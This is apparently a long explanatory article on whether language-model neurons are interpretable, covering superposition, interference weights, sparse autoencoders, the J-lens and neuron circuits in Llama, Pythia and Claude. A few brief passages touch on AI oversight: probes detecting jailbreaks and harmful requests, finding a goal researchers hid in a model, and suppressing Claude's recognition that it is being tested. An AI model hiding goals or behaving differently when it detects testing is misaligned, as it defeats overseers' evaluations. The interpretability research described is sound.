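Linsefors proposed a compromise in November 2026. She thinks a typical transformer compresses features in roughly this way in its residual stream, but not in its MLP neurons. She limits the claim to well-trained models near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

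Part of her argument is that the residual stream needs compression much more. In Llama 3.1 8B, 458,752 neurons all write into a stream of only 4,096 numbers per token, or 112 neurons for each number. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, their output vectors couldn't all be at right angles. The stream also has to carry the identity of each token. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, models must fit tens of thousands of tokens, as well as more abstract meanings, into a few thousand dimensions. The study it reports, by Liu, Liu and Gore, attributes the steady improvement of larger models to superposition.

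Superposition is more practical in high-dimensional spaces because random directions overlap less. Two random directions typically overlap by about 0.5 in four dimensions, but by only about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. The number of directions that can fit while the overlap between any two stays below a small fixed limit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Linsefors's main objection to packing features into the neurons as well is noise. A neuron that reads from a crowded stream already receives a little of many features it isn't meant to detect. If the neurons are crowded too, each layer adds more interference and passes it on. A network could use some of its neurons to clean up these errors, but she thinks it would probably lose more than it gained.

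She also cites a measurement from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, which Linsefors co-authored. The paper uses a method that breaks up a model's weights rather than its activations. It looks for simple pieces that add up to the original weights, only a few of which the model needs on any one input. In the MLP layers, fewer pieces were in use than there were neurons. One would expect more pieces if the layers were computing many more features than they have neurons.

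This counts for less if the method misses anything. It can easily miss a piece that matters once in ten million tokens, and rare features are the ones most likely to share neurons. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* counts differently, by estimating how many neurons a network would need to hold its features without interference. The estimate closely matches the true value in toy models, but it relies on a sparse autoencoder to find the features, so the autoencoder's mistakes affect the estimate too.

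The word-pair neurons in Pythia are the most direct evidence against Linsefors's claim. They are MLP neurons, they respond to far more phrases than there are neurons, and combinations of them identify phrases that no single neuron can. Her argument about noise is weakest for word pairs, because no two of them occur at the same token. It is stronger for later layers, where many features are active at once. Superposition in the early layers, with little of it later, would fit both the noise argument and what Gurnee and colleagues found.

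Even if Linsefors is right, her claim rules out only one cause of mixing. Most neurons could still be unreadable because of misaligned features, accidents of training or concepts that nobody recognises. Readable neurons also aren't evidence that the stream is free of superposition.

### Connections that nobody wanted

If features overlap in the residual stream, so do the connections between them. In the pentagon, a unit that writes one feature into the stream also connects, at 31 per cent of full strength, to any unit that reads a neighbouring feature, even if the two features are unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights. They reinterpret the 2022 toy model as a set of simple circuits, one for each feature, that all pass through the same low-dimensional space.

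Researchers trained two toy networks from different random starts, each representing 100 features in 20 dimensions, and compared their connections. The useful connections were clearly positive in both networks, while the interfering ones in one network were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic version, useful and interfering connections overlapped in size, so researchers couldn't isolate the useful ones by ignoring small connections. Interference may also help an attacker, who can disturb one feature by slightly changing many others. In the original toy models, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed.

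In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found the same thing in a transformer trained on real text. The model has one layer and 2.9 million weights, and must fit 4,096 tokens into a residual stream of 256 numbers. They multiplied its matrices together to get a "virtual weight" for every direct connection, for example from each input token to each possible next token.

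One of their examples is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model processes in pieces. After "IN", it should predict "E". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse. It has very little effect in practice, because other parts of the model lower the score for "utions" enough to outweigh it. The model predicts "E" because every part gives it a fairly high score, although none ranks it first.

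To measure this, Turner and colleagues scored each connection for effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is how much the connection changes the model's predictions, and helpfulness is how much worse the predictions become without it. The "utions" connection was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from the same token, and its helpfulness was negative. Across the model, the most effective connections were nearly all helpful, and harmful ones appeared only at lower levels of effectiveness. The size of a virtual weight was a much poorer guide to whether a connection was helpful.

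This is strong evidence for the half of Linsefors's claim about the stream. It doesn't depend on interpreting any feature, since both ends of the connection are tokens. Some of the harmful connections might have faded with more training, because the model's loss was still falling when training stopped. But a stream with 16 tokens for every dimension can't keep them all apart, however long training lasts. The study doesn't test the half about neurons, because Turner and colleagues assumed that the MLP neurons were polysemantic and replaced them with 4,096 features from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but imitates a layer's computation.

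Turner and colleagues had hoped that removing the interference would leave a small set of connections that a person could read. The 2.9 million weights become about 331 million virtual ones when written out in full. Removing the least effective 70 per cent raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3. Removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07, but still left about 50 million connections in a model with a single layer. Nearly half of the connections in a random sample were helpful on average, though many only slightly, so better filtering alone is unlikely to reduce the number much further. They think the way forward is to find better units for describing the model.

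## A one-layer language model and the turn away from neurons

If a network mixes features because its design makes mixing worthwhile, a different design might prevent it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried this at Anthropic by changing the nonlinearity in the MLP layers. Most nonlinearities act on each neuron separately. Theirs, called SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

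SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ)

Here *xᵢ* is the weighted sum of neuron *i*, and the denominator adds up the exponentials for every neuron in the layer. The multiplier exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ), called the softmax, is the neuron's share of a total of 1. Exponentials grow so fast that the neurons with the largest sums get nearly all of that total.

| Sums in a layer of four neurons | After SoLU |
|---|---|
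| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.8, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

SoLU leaves a feature with its own neuron almost unchanged, but shrinks one spread evenly over four neurons to a quarter of its size. This should push the network to give features their own neurons. SoLU also made the network perform about as badly as an ordinary model 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a step after SoLU that rescales the layer's activations to a standard size.

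The researchers then compared SoLU models with ordinary ones at five sizes, from one layer to 64, drawing 60 random neurons from each model. For each neuron, some of the researchers had a minute or two to look at about twenty passages on which it fired strongly, without knowing which model it came from. They counted the neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 35 per cent of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary versions and about 60 per cent in the SoLU versions. At 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the shares were 33 and 42 per cent, a difference of about five neurons, which could be due to chance.

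The rescaling step complicates the result because it cancels the denominator in the formula, which is the same for every neuron in the layer. The network therefore computes exactly what it would with x × exp(x) in place of SoLU. That function still favours large values, but the competition between neurons affects only the activations the researchers examined, which were taken before the rescaling. A feature spread thinly over many neurons appears weak before the rescaling and regains its size afterwards.

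One of the researchers checked this on a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in phrases about parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples from before and after the rescaling, and weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after it. He knew which group each example came from, so the result is only suggestive. Still, Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU may make some features easier to read by hiding others. They also took the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since the model improved once it could use spread-out features again.

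They later added a warning that their test had been a poor guide, because top examples show only whether a neuron has one meaning when it fires strongly. A design that rewards strong activations with a single meaning can pass the test even if weaker activations still have mixed meanings.

### Mixing without superposition

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes other attempts at Anthropic that went further, using models in which only one neuron could fire at a time. These models couldn't use superposition, because there were no combinations of neurons to read, but their neurons were still polysemantic.

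They explain this with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common and never occur together, and each one predicts a different next token. The model's loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct token.

| The neuron fires on | What the model has to guess | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing for A, one of three tokens otherwise | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 |
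| A and B | One of two tokens every time | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The mixed neuron gives better predictions, so training will push the model toward it. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing a language model's design can't make it fully monosemantic. The example assumes that features outnumber neurons, since with four neurons each feature could have its own. It also doesn't show which features will share a neuron. If A and B predicted similar tokens, combining them would harm predictions less than combining A with C, so the same pressure could produce neurons for broad groups of related things, as Cammarata describes in image networks.

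### 512 neurons and a blind rating

Bricken and colleagues therefore left the model as it was and tried to separate its features after training. They trained a one-layer transformer, with 512 ReLU neurons and a residual stream of 128 numbers, on 100 billion tokens from the Pile. Only the final step of a one-layer model comes after the neurons, so the weights show almost directly which tokens each neuron makes more likely.

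One of the 512 neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to websites) and Korean text, which have no obvious connection. Neuron 489 responds to a mixture of languages other than English. It could be a mixed neuron or a fairly readable neuron for foreign text.

To find out what the typical neuron was like, Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated a random selection of neurons alongside features from the new method, without knowing which were which. For each one, the group divided the range of activations into 11 equal intervals and sampled text from all of them, which avoids the weakness of the SoLU test. Jermyn formed a hypothesis and then gave points for four things:

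| Criterion | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| His confidence in the hypothesis | 3 |
| How well the activating text fits it | 5 |
| How well the tokens made more likely fit it | 3 |
| How specific it is | 3 |

Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and features. The maximum score was 14, and the group considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, which means that he usually couldn't form any hypothesis about what a neuron was doing.

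The gap was smaller in an automatic test. Claude wrote a description of each unit from the text that activated it, and a language model then used the description to predict whether the unit would make a given token more likely. The predictions were right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The median of 0 looks very different from the 35 per cent of ordinary neurons that passed the SoLU test. The two studies used different models, but much of the gap probably comes from sampling the whole range of activations. A single person, who had helped develop the method, did the rating. He may sometimes have been able to guess whether he was rating a neuron or a learned feature, because features tend to fire much more rarely.

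The model's size matters more for the wider dispute. It had only 512 neurons to cover everything from Korean to web traffic, whereas Llama 3.1 8B has nearly 900 times as many. If neurons mix features because there are too few of them, a model this small should be one of the worst for finding readable neurons. But OpenAI's descriptions of neurons scored lower on larger models, so having more neurons doesn't guarantee that they are easier to interpret.

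### How a sparse autoencoder works

The new method was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the first one's activations as a sum of a few directions. At each token, it receives the list *x* of 512 activations and turns it into a longer list *f*, with one number for each learned feature:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

It then tries to rebuild the original list from these numbers:

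x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of *W_d* is one feature's direction, with length 1, and *f* gives the amount of each direction to add. The two *b* terms are constants that the autoencoder learns along with its weights. Training minimises the average of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The squared term is the error in the rebuilt list. The other term adds a penalty for every feature in use, and the constant *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the autoencoder could copy the neurons one by one and learn nothing.

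The four-neuron code for six features shows why the penalty helps. In that code, a French text produces the activations (1, 1, 0, 0). The autoencoder could describe this as one unit of neuron 1 plus one unit of neuron 2, for a penalty of 2λ. It could also learn the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and use it at a strength of 1.41, for a penalty of only 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the activations almost exactly, so training favours the single direction, which is the French feature, without needing any texts labelled as French.

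French poetry remains ambiguous, because law and chemistry together would explain the same activations with the same penalty. The penalty also makes the French feature slightly too weak, because the loss for the French text is lowest when the feature's strength is 1.41 − λ/2 rather than the true value of 1.41.

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion lists of activations, and mostly studied one with 4,096. Of those, 168 never fired on 100 million examples and another 292 rarely fired. The group left these out of the ratings.

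### A feature for Arabic script

One of the features responds to text in the Arabic script, which Persian and Urdu also use. It was convenient to study because a program can recognise the script from its characters. Only 0.13 per cent of the tokens in the data are in Arabic script, but they make up 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25 per cent when the feature is barely active to 98 per cent when it is strongly active, so even a good feature is less reliable at low activations.

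The feature also misses some Arabic, such as the prefix "al-" (the equivalent of "the"), on which a different Arabic feature fires. Across 40 million tokens, its activations correlated at 0.74 with the program's test for Arabic script.

The feature makes Arabic characters more likely, and removing it from the activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. These effects are stronger evidence for the feature's label than the activations alone, because the autoencoder is trained without information about how the model uses the activations.

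No single neuron would have revealed the Arabic script feature. When the researchers searched the top 20 examples for every neuron, they found Arabic script only once. The feature's direction has weights of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. Neuron 489 follows the feature most closely, but it responds to a mixture of languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Yet an autoencoder trained on a second copy of the model, with a different random start, learned a feature whose activations correlated with this one at 0.91.

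The median correlation between a feature and its best match in the other copy was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Neel Nanda repeated the work on another one-layer model. In a comment published with the paper, he reported that a single neuron could approximate only about 4 per cent of features well, and that about 92 per cent were spread over more than ten neurons.

### What the features leave out

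According to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), most interpretability tools now rely on learned features, directions in the residual stream, or models that describe activations in words, and few use neurons. But learned features also have problems, including how much they miss.

When Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with a reconstruction from 4,096 features, the model lost 21 per cent of the benefit of its MLP layer. With 131,072 features, or 256 for every neuron, it still lost 5.5 per cent.

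Larger autoencoders also split features into more specific ones. The autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, and the one with 4,096 had three. One responded more to letters, another responded more to digits, and the third responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text, a distinction the researchers hadn't thought to look for. The next size up had many more base64 features. One of the larger autoencoders had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts.

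Bricken and colleagues suspect that a small autoencoder gives a coarse summary of the model and a larger one adds detail. That would make the splitting harmless, but it also means that the number of features in a model, unlike its fixed number of neurons, depends partly on the size of the autoencoder, as does what counts as a feature.

The gaps are larger in larger models. By mid-2024, Anthropic had extracted 13 million features from a version of Claude. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah pointed out that these included features for some neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but that Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops there. He assumed that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, and estimated that the model had at least a hundred times more features than the autoencoder had found. Most would be so rare that finding them might be impossible in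 practice.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, concludes that the error "shows no signs of going away". It adds that larger autoencoders pick up new concepts that were previously part of the error, so the error isn't just noise. But training a very large autoencoder could take more compute than training the original model. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an autoencoder with 100 features per neuron, for one layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion weights.

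### Tests on practical tasks

An incomplete list of features might still be useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of the company's open models. They trained classifiers on one set of requests and tested them on others, including jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards) that were absent from the training set. They expected a classifier that used only a few readable features to work better on new requests, because it would have less chance to learn accidental patterns.

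An ordinary linear probe, which can use every coordinate of the residual stream, separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, even on the new set of requests. The best single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new set. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

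Part of the reason was the reconstruction error. The autoencoder lost information that mattered most for unfamiliar kinds of request. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its score fell by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of request but by 0.048 on new ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

The features did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated the two groups seemed to respond to question marks. It could tell the groups apart because only the harmless requests included questions. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that simpler methods could also detect such flaws. It reports that autoencoders sometimes did better than the simpler methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of simpler classifiers brought no consistent improvement.

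Smith and colleagues gave autoencoder research a lower priority after this and other disappointing results. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment was a poor test. He argued that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not give better classifiers, because a rule based on a few concepts might not carry over to new data. A member of the team replied that they had based the decision on several failures, and that such a large gap suggested the autoencoder hadn't found the right concept.

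Marks is right that this is weak evidence about whether the features are real. But the lost information is a problem even on his view, since a perfect list would have kept it. Google DeepMind still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a goal that researchers had hidden in a model, but it recommends simpler tools for known targets. When Anthropic wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising that it was being tested, the best method used a direction computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

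These studies compared autoencoders with probes and other simple methods, so they don't show that neurons would have done better. Researchers have since directly compared neurons with autoencoder features as building blocks for circuits.

### Good scores on random networks

Features might also look readable even when the model has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues had checked for this by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model and training an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. The autoencoder produced many features for single tokens, such as "span" or "file", but the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. They concluded that the richer features in the original model came from what it had learned.

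Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the check on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size and trained autoencoders on the residual stream. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a description, the language model read text with certain tokens marked and predicted whether those tokens activated the feature.

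In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smaller models, which fits what Bricken and colleagues had found in a one-layer model. Scores fell close to chance only when Heap and colleagues gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared.

That last result suggests why features from random networks can score highly. A random network still receives the same numbers whenever the same token appears, so its activations carry information about which token it received. A feature that fires on one token is easy to describe and gets a high score, even though the network has learned nothing about that token. Features from random networks did concentrate on fewer tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

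So a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found what a model learned. This doesn't count against the Arabic feature, because Bricken and colleagues also tested its effect on the model's predictions. The scoring method can also be applied to neurons, so automatic descriptions of neurons need the same check.

### One direction, four tasks

Autoencoders also rest on an assumption about what a direction means, which Olah divides into two parts. "Composition as addition" means that a model represents two features together by adding their directions. "Intensity as scaling" means that scaling up a direction represents more of the same feature, or greater confidence in it. If a text is probably about Monday but doesn't say so clearly, the Monday direction should be weaker but still mean Monday. Olah says that if representations don't work this way, it is "back to the drawing board"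 for much of the field.

The steering results that Hewitt published in November 2026 count against both parts. One direction steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths, so increasing the strength didn't just amplify the same effect. The sum of two directions steered the model towards a task unrelated to what either did alone.

An autoencoder gives each direction one label, regardless of how strongly the direction is active. If a model can respond in four ways to four amounts of the same direction, a label based on strong activations may be wrong for weak ones. The Arabic feature may be an example, since it was much less specific at low activations, though noise could also explain this.

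Hewitt addresses the objection that he trained these directions to behave oddly. He replies that he sees no reason to call an autoencoder's directions more natural, and that directions found by training steer models better. But steering well doesn't show that the model uses a direction on its own. An autoencoder at least learns from activations that the model produces on real text. It would help to know how often those activations contain Hewitt's direction at each of the four strengths, and what the model does in those cases. Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave as Olah describes, and argues only that researchers shouldn't rely on their doing so.

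The problem also applies to neurons, because giving a neuron's output vector a single meaning requires the same assumption. Researchers can test the meanings of both neurons and learned features at the activation strengths that occur in ordinary text.

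## The John neuron in Llama: judging a neuron by what it writes

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John". It fires and has this effect on both a prompt about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). Judged only by these inputs, the neuron looks polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap published this example in November 2026 as part of Anthropic's fellows programme. They re-examined three common objections to studying neurons: that a neuron often fires on unrelated inputs, that the way a model represents a concept changes between layers, and that facts are spread over many neurons. They looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. Choi and colleagues' automatic description of neuron 2760, which covers only when the neuron activates, doesn't mention John.

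The sign of this neuron's effect is also easy to get wrong. Whenever its gate is open, its activation is negative, so it adds the negative of its stored output vector. Someone who compared the stored vector with the vocabulary and forgot the sign would wrongly conclude that the neuron suppresses "John".

The neuron's inputs may also be more alike than the prompts are. Layer 28 is near the end of a 32-layer model, and the neuron reads the residual stream, not the text. If earlier layers have already computed the answer "John", the neuron may be responding to that result in both cases.

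### The Jacobian lens

Comparing an output vector directly with the stored token vectors is known as the logit lens. It works poorly for early neurons because later layers transform what those neurons write. Researchers at Anthropic introduced a correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each layer, they measured how a small change in the residual stream *h* alters the stream after the final layer, and averaged the results:

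J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

*J* is a matrix, and the average runs over a thousand prompts. It covers the effects on the token where the change happens and on every later token. To read a vector, the lens multiplies it by *J* and then applies the model's usual final step:

word probabilities = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

*W_U* holds the stored token vectors, *norm* is the rescaling before the final step, and the softmax turns scores into probabilities. The same formula without *J* is the logit lens.

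Suppose the stream has only two numbers, and the stored vectors for "blue" and "John" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). An early neuron has the output vector (1, 0), so the logit lens gives "blue". But suppose later layers usually cancel most of the first number and write a large second one, so that *J* turns (1, 0) into (0.2, 3). The J-lens then gives "John", which is the word the vector usually makes the model say.

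Averaging over prompts separates a vector's general effect from its effect in one context. When a prompt is a question about legs, strengthening the idea of a spider makes "eight" more likely. Few of the thousand prompts are about legs, so this effect mostly disappears from the average, while the tendency to mention spiders remains.

*J-Space* (2026), an explanation of the method, compares the two lenses on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" in a small Gemma model with 34 layers. In the lower layers shown, the logit lens gave words such as "been" and "not", and "spider" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" was the top word from layer 22 to layer 24, and later layers gave "legs" and "claws".

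Experiments also give causal evidence that these readings mean something. When the Anthropic researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. But such swaps often fail. *J-Space* reports that in a larger set of tests, swaps at normal strength produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and swaps at double strength did so in 101.

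The lens only has labels for concepts that fit into a single token, and its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. It can also miss information that the model isn't about to put into words, such as syntax. GPT-2's entropy neurons would be hard to recognise with the lens because they favour no particular words. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some token positions contribute very noisy measurements that corrupt the average. Its improved version of the lens, the J++ lens, fits a separate matrix to each cluster of similar activations and gives little weight to the clusters that produce poor readings.

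### How often a neuron adds two things at once

Training fixes a neuron's output vector, so the neuron can't add "John" on one text and "purple" on another unless its activation changes sign. But a single vector can point partly towards both words. Every firing would then add both, and later layers would have to ignore the wrong one. Shone and Dunlap read output vectors with the J-lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled.

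This is evidence against one form of polysemanticity, but the neuron still fires on a mix of inputs. A neuron that fired at random would pass the same test, as long as its output vector pointed towards a single concept. The test therefore doesn't distinguish a neuron that adds "John" only when a John is relevant from one that also adds it in unrelated text, such as recipes and tax forms. To distinguish them, researchers have to check whether the neuron fires where its output is useful. It does in both example prompts, where "John" is the right word.

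The words "at once" also matter for gated neurons, because their two poles could point towards unrelated concepts. Each firing would still add only one of those concepts, but the whole neuron would need two descriptions.

Another difficulty is that the lens labels concepts with words, which can have several meanings. A neuron that made "bank" more likely in texts about both rivers and money would seem to add one concept. The same problem arises with "John", which refers to an evangelist in one prompt and a piece of software in the other. The neuron has a single function if that function is to help produce the word. But if a concept is supposed to be something in the world, the neuron is more like the CLIP neuron for Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip, which are linked by their spelling.

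We may also learn little from the count about the neurons for which the evidence of superposition is strongest. Gurnee and colleagues found their word-pair neurons in Pythia's early layers, where the J-lens works worst and a single neuron's output doesn't have to correspond to a phrase such as "social security".

For the rest of the network, the neuron's output matters most. Later layers receive the same vector from neuron 2760 whether the prompt is about scripture or hacking, so they can't use this neuron to tell the two apart. Someone monitoring the model for misuse would care about that difference, so they would learn little from seeing the neuron fire. Tigges and colleagues require more of a neuron's description, including that it predict when the neuron fires.

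### Moving an output to another layer

The second objection was that a vector might mean different things in different layers. If so, researchers would need a separate dictionary for each layer, and neurons in different layers could have the same output vector but unrelated functions. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. If a vector from layer 12 has the same effect when added at layer 20, it means the same thing in both. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

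The residual stream gives some reason to expect this. Each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it, so what a neuron writes in layer 12 is still part of the sum at layer 20 unless something cancels it. If layers used different codes, it would be harder for later layers to use what earlier layers wrote.

A tool designed to correct for changes between layers can still find a stable code if most of the change happens near the ends of the network. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a similar pattern, in which coherent content appears only after an initial band of layers, and abstract concepts give way in the last few layers to the words the model is about to produce.

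What a neuron writes may keep the same meaning across layers but change meaning with its strength. The J-lens estimates the effect of a small change and assumes that twice the change has twice the effect. That assumption failed for the steering vector that Hewitt trained, and it is least reliable for large changes, such as those a strongly firing neuron makes. Switching neurons off at their natural activations therefore tests their role better than the lens alone.

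### Facts spread over many neurons

Dai and colleagues had argued that about four neurons express a fact in BERT. In the models they studied, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They conclude that models recall a fact through several paths, each of which a person can interpret.

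A neuron can contribute to an answer even if removing it leaves the answer unchanged. Suppose ten neurons each add 0.5 to the score for "John", for a total of 5, and the next-best answer has a score of 3. Removing any one neuron leaves 4.5, so the answer is still "John". The score falls below 3 only if at least five are removed. Ablating the neurons one at a time would therefore make each seem unimportant, even though all ten raise the score for "John".

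The fact is then distributed as in Olah's compositional code, not his dense one. The third finding supports this kind of distribution, which makes a fact hard to delete but not necessarily hard to understand.

The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as related. For the Gospel question, neurons for religion, books, authors and men's names would all qualify. The evidence is also somewhat circular, because a search for neurons that affect the answer "John" will tend to pick neurons whose output vectors favour "John". The result would be more convincing if judges could match each set of neurons to its fact without being told which fact it came from.

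### Detecting and steering with neurons

If neurons are readable, they should be useful without further training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested this by using neurons to detect harmful text and neurons' output vectors to steer a model. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on their top examples, automatic descriptions and J-lens readings. Unlike the usual methods, this required no labelled examples.

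The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

The difference between the two results fits what the John neuron suggests. Detection depends on when a neuron fires, and a neuron with a clear output can fire on a mixture of texts. Steering uses only the output vector, so it doesn't matter which texts make the neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because the model adds the vector whenever the context matches the neuron's input weights.

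Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoder features were also worse than a trained probe at detecting harmful requests. The neurons' similar result is therefore a reason to use a classifier when good labels are available, but not a reason to prefer autoencoders.

### Measuring a circuit made of neurons

The J-lens gives a vector's average effect, but explaining a particular answer requires knowing which neurons contributed to it. Most work on circuits has used sparse autoencoders or similar tools for this, because researchers assumed that a circuit made of neurons would be too large. Arora, Wu and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce tested this assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) and found it wrong for a standard grammar task.

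The task was to match a verb to its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "have" to "has", and after "The secretary near the cars" it should prefer "has". The researchers used four types of sentence, with 300 pairs for finding each circuit and 40 others for testing it. They measured the model's preference *m* as the correct verb form's score minus the other form's score.

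They then checked each circuit in two ways:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the whole model − m with nothing)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the whole model − m with nothing)

"With nothing" means that every unit under study is set to its average activation. "With only the circuit" means that units in the circuit work normally and the others are set to their averages. Suppose the whole model scores the correct verb 4 points above the incorrect one, and scores the two equally when every unit is at its average. If the gap is 3.6 points with only the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. If the gap is 0.4 points without the circuit, its completeness score is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness score of 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name.

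Testing every possible set of neurons would take far too long, so Arora and colleagues gave each neuron a score and kept the highest. The method is called RelP:

score = (activation on this sentence − activation on its partner) × slope

The slope estimates how much *m* would change if the neuron's activation rose by 1. If a neuron's activation is 5 on the plural sentence and 1 on the singular one, and the slope is 0.2, its score is 0.8.

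Ordinary slopes can mislead in a deep network because they describe only very small changes. Integrated gradients, the method used to find the knowledge neurons, averages the slope over many steps instead, which took ten backward passes here. RelP needs only one backward pass because it calculates the slopes in a simplified copy of the model. The copy fixes the attention weights, the rescaling factor and the curved part of SiLU at their values for the given sentence, leaving mostly multiplication and addition.

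Each gated neuron still multiplies two sums together, so multiplying each value by its slope would count the neuron's contribution twice. If the two values are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but this calculation gives 3 × 2 plus 2 × 3, or 12. RelP halves both terms, so the total is 6 again. The researchers used the simplified copy only to choose the neurons and tested the circuits on the original model.

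### Neurons against autoencoder features

Circuits of about 200 neurons, out of nearly half a million, had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. They were about as small as circuits made of autoencoder features. Neuron circuits found with integrated gradients had to be somewhat larger, and RelP closed that gap. Tests on two Gemma models supported the result.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output instead of the neurons' activations. The rotation argument applies to those coordinates, and to the ones Bolukbasi and colleagues studied in BERT. Using the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

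Neurons and autoencoder features tied in the comparison, but neurons are more practical because they need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. An autoencoder circuit in the comparison could include that error as one of its units, although nobody can say what the error means.

Grammatical number may be an unusually favourable case, because a model needs it so often. Arora and colleagues also compared neurons mainly with one family of autoencoders for Llama, and a better family might produce smaller circuits. A small circuit also isn't necessarily readable, because the test measures how many neurons a task needs, not whether each neuron has a job we can describe.

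### From Dallas to Austin

They also looked at readability in a second task, in which the model had to answer questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" This requires going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues had used learned features to trace the same two steps in a Claude model in 2025.

For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues kept every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5 per cent of the total score of the five most likely next tokens. They excluded 12 neurons by hand, which left 257. They then picked 23 of these with particularly meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups.

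| Group | Neurons | What some of them respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Capitals in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | Phrases about capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | For one of them, words ending in "un" |

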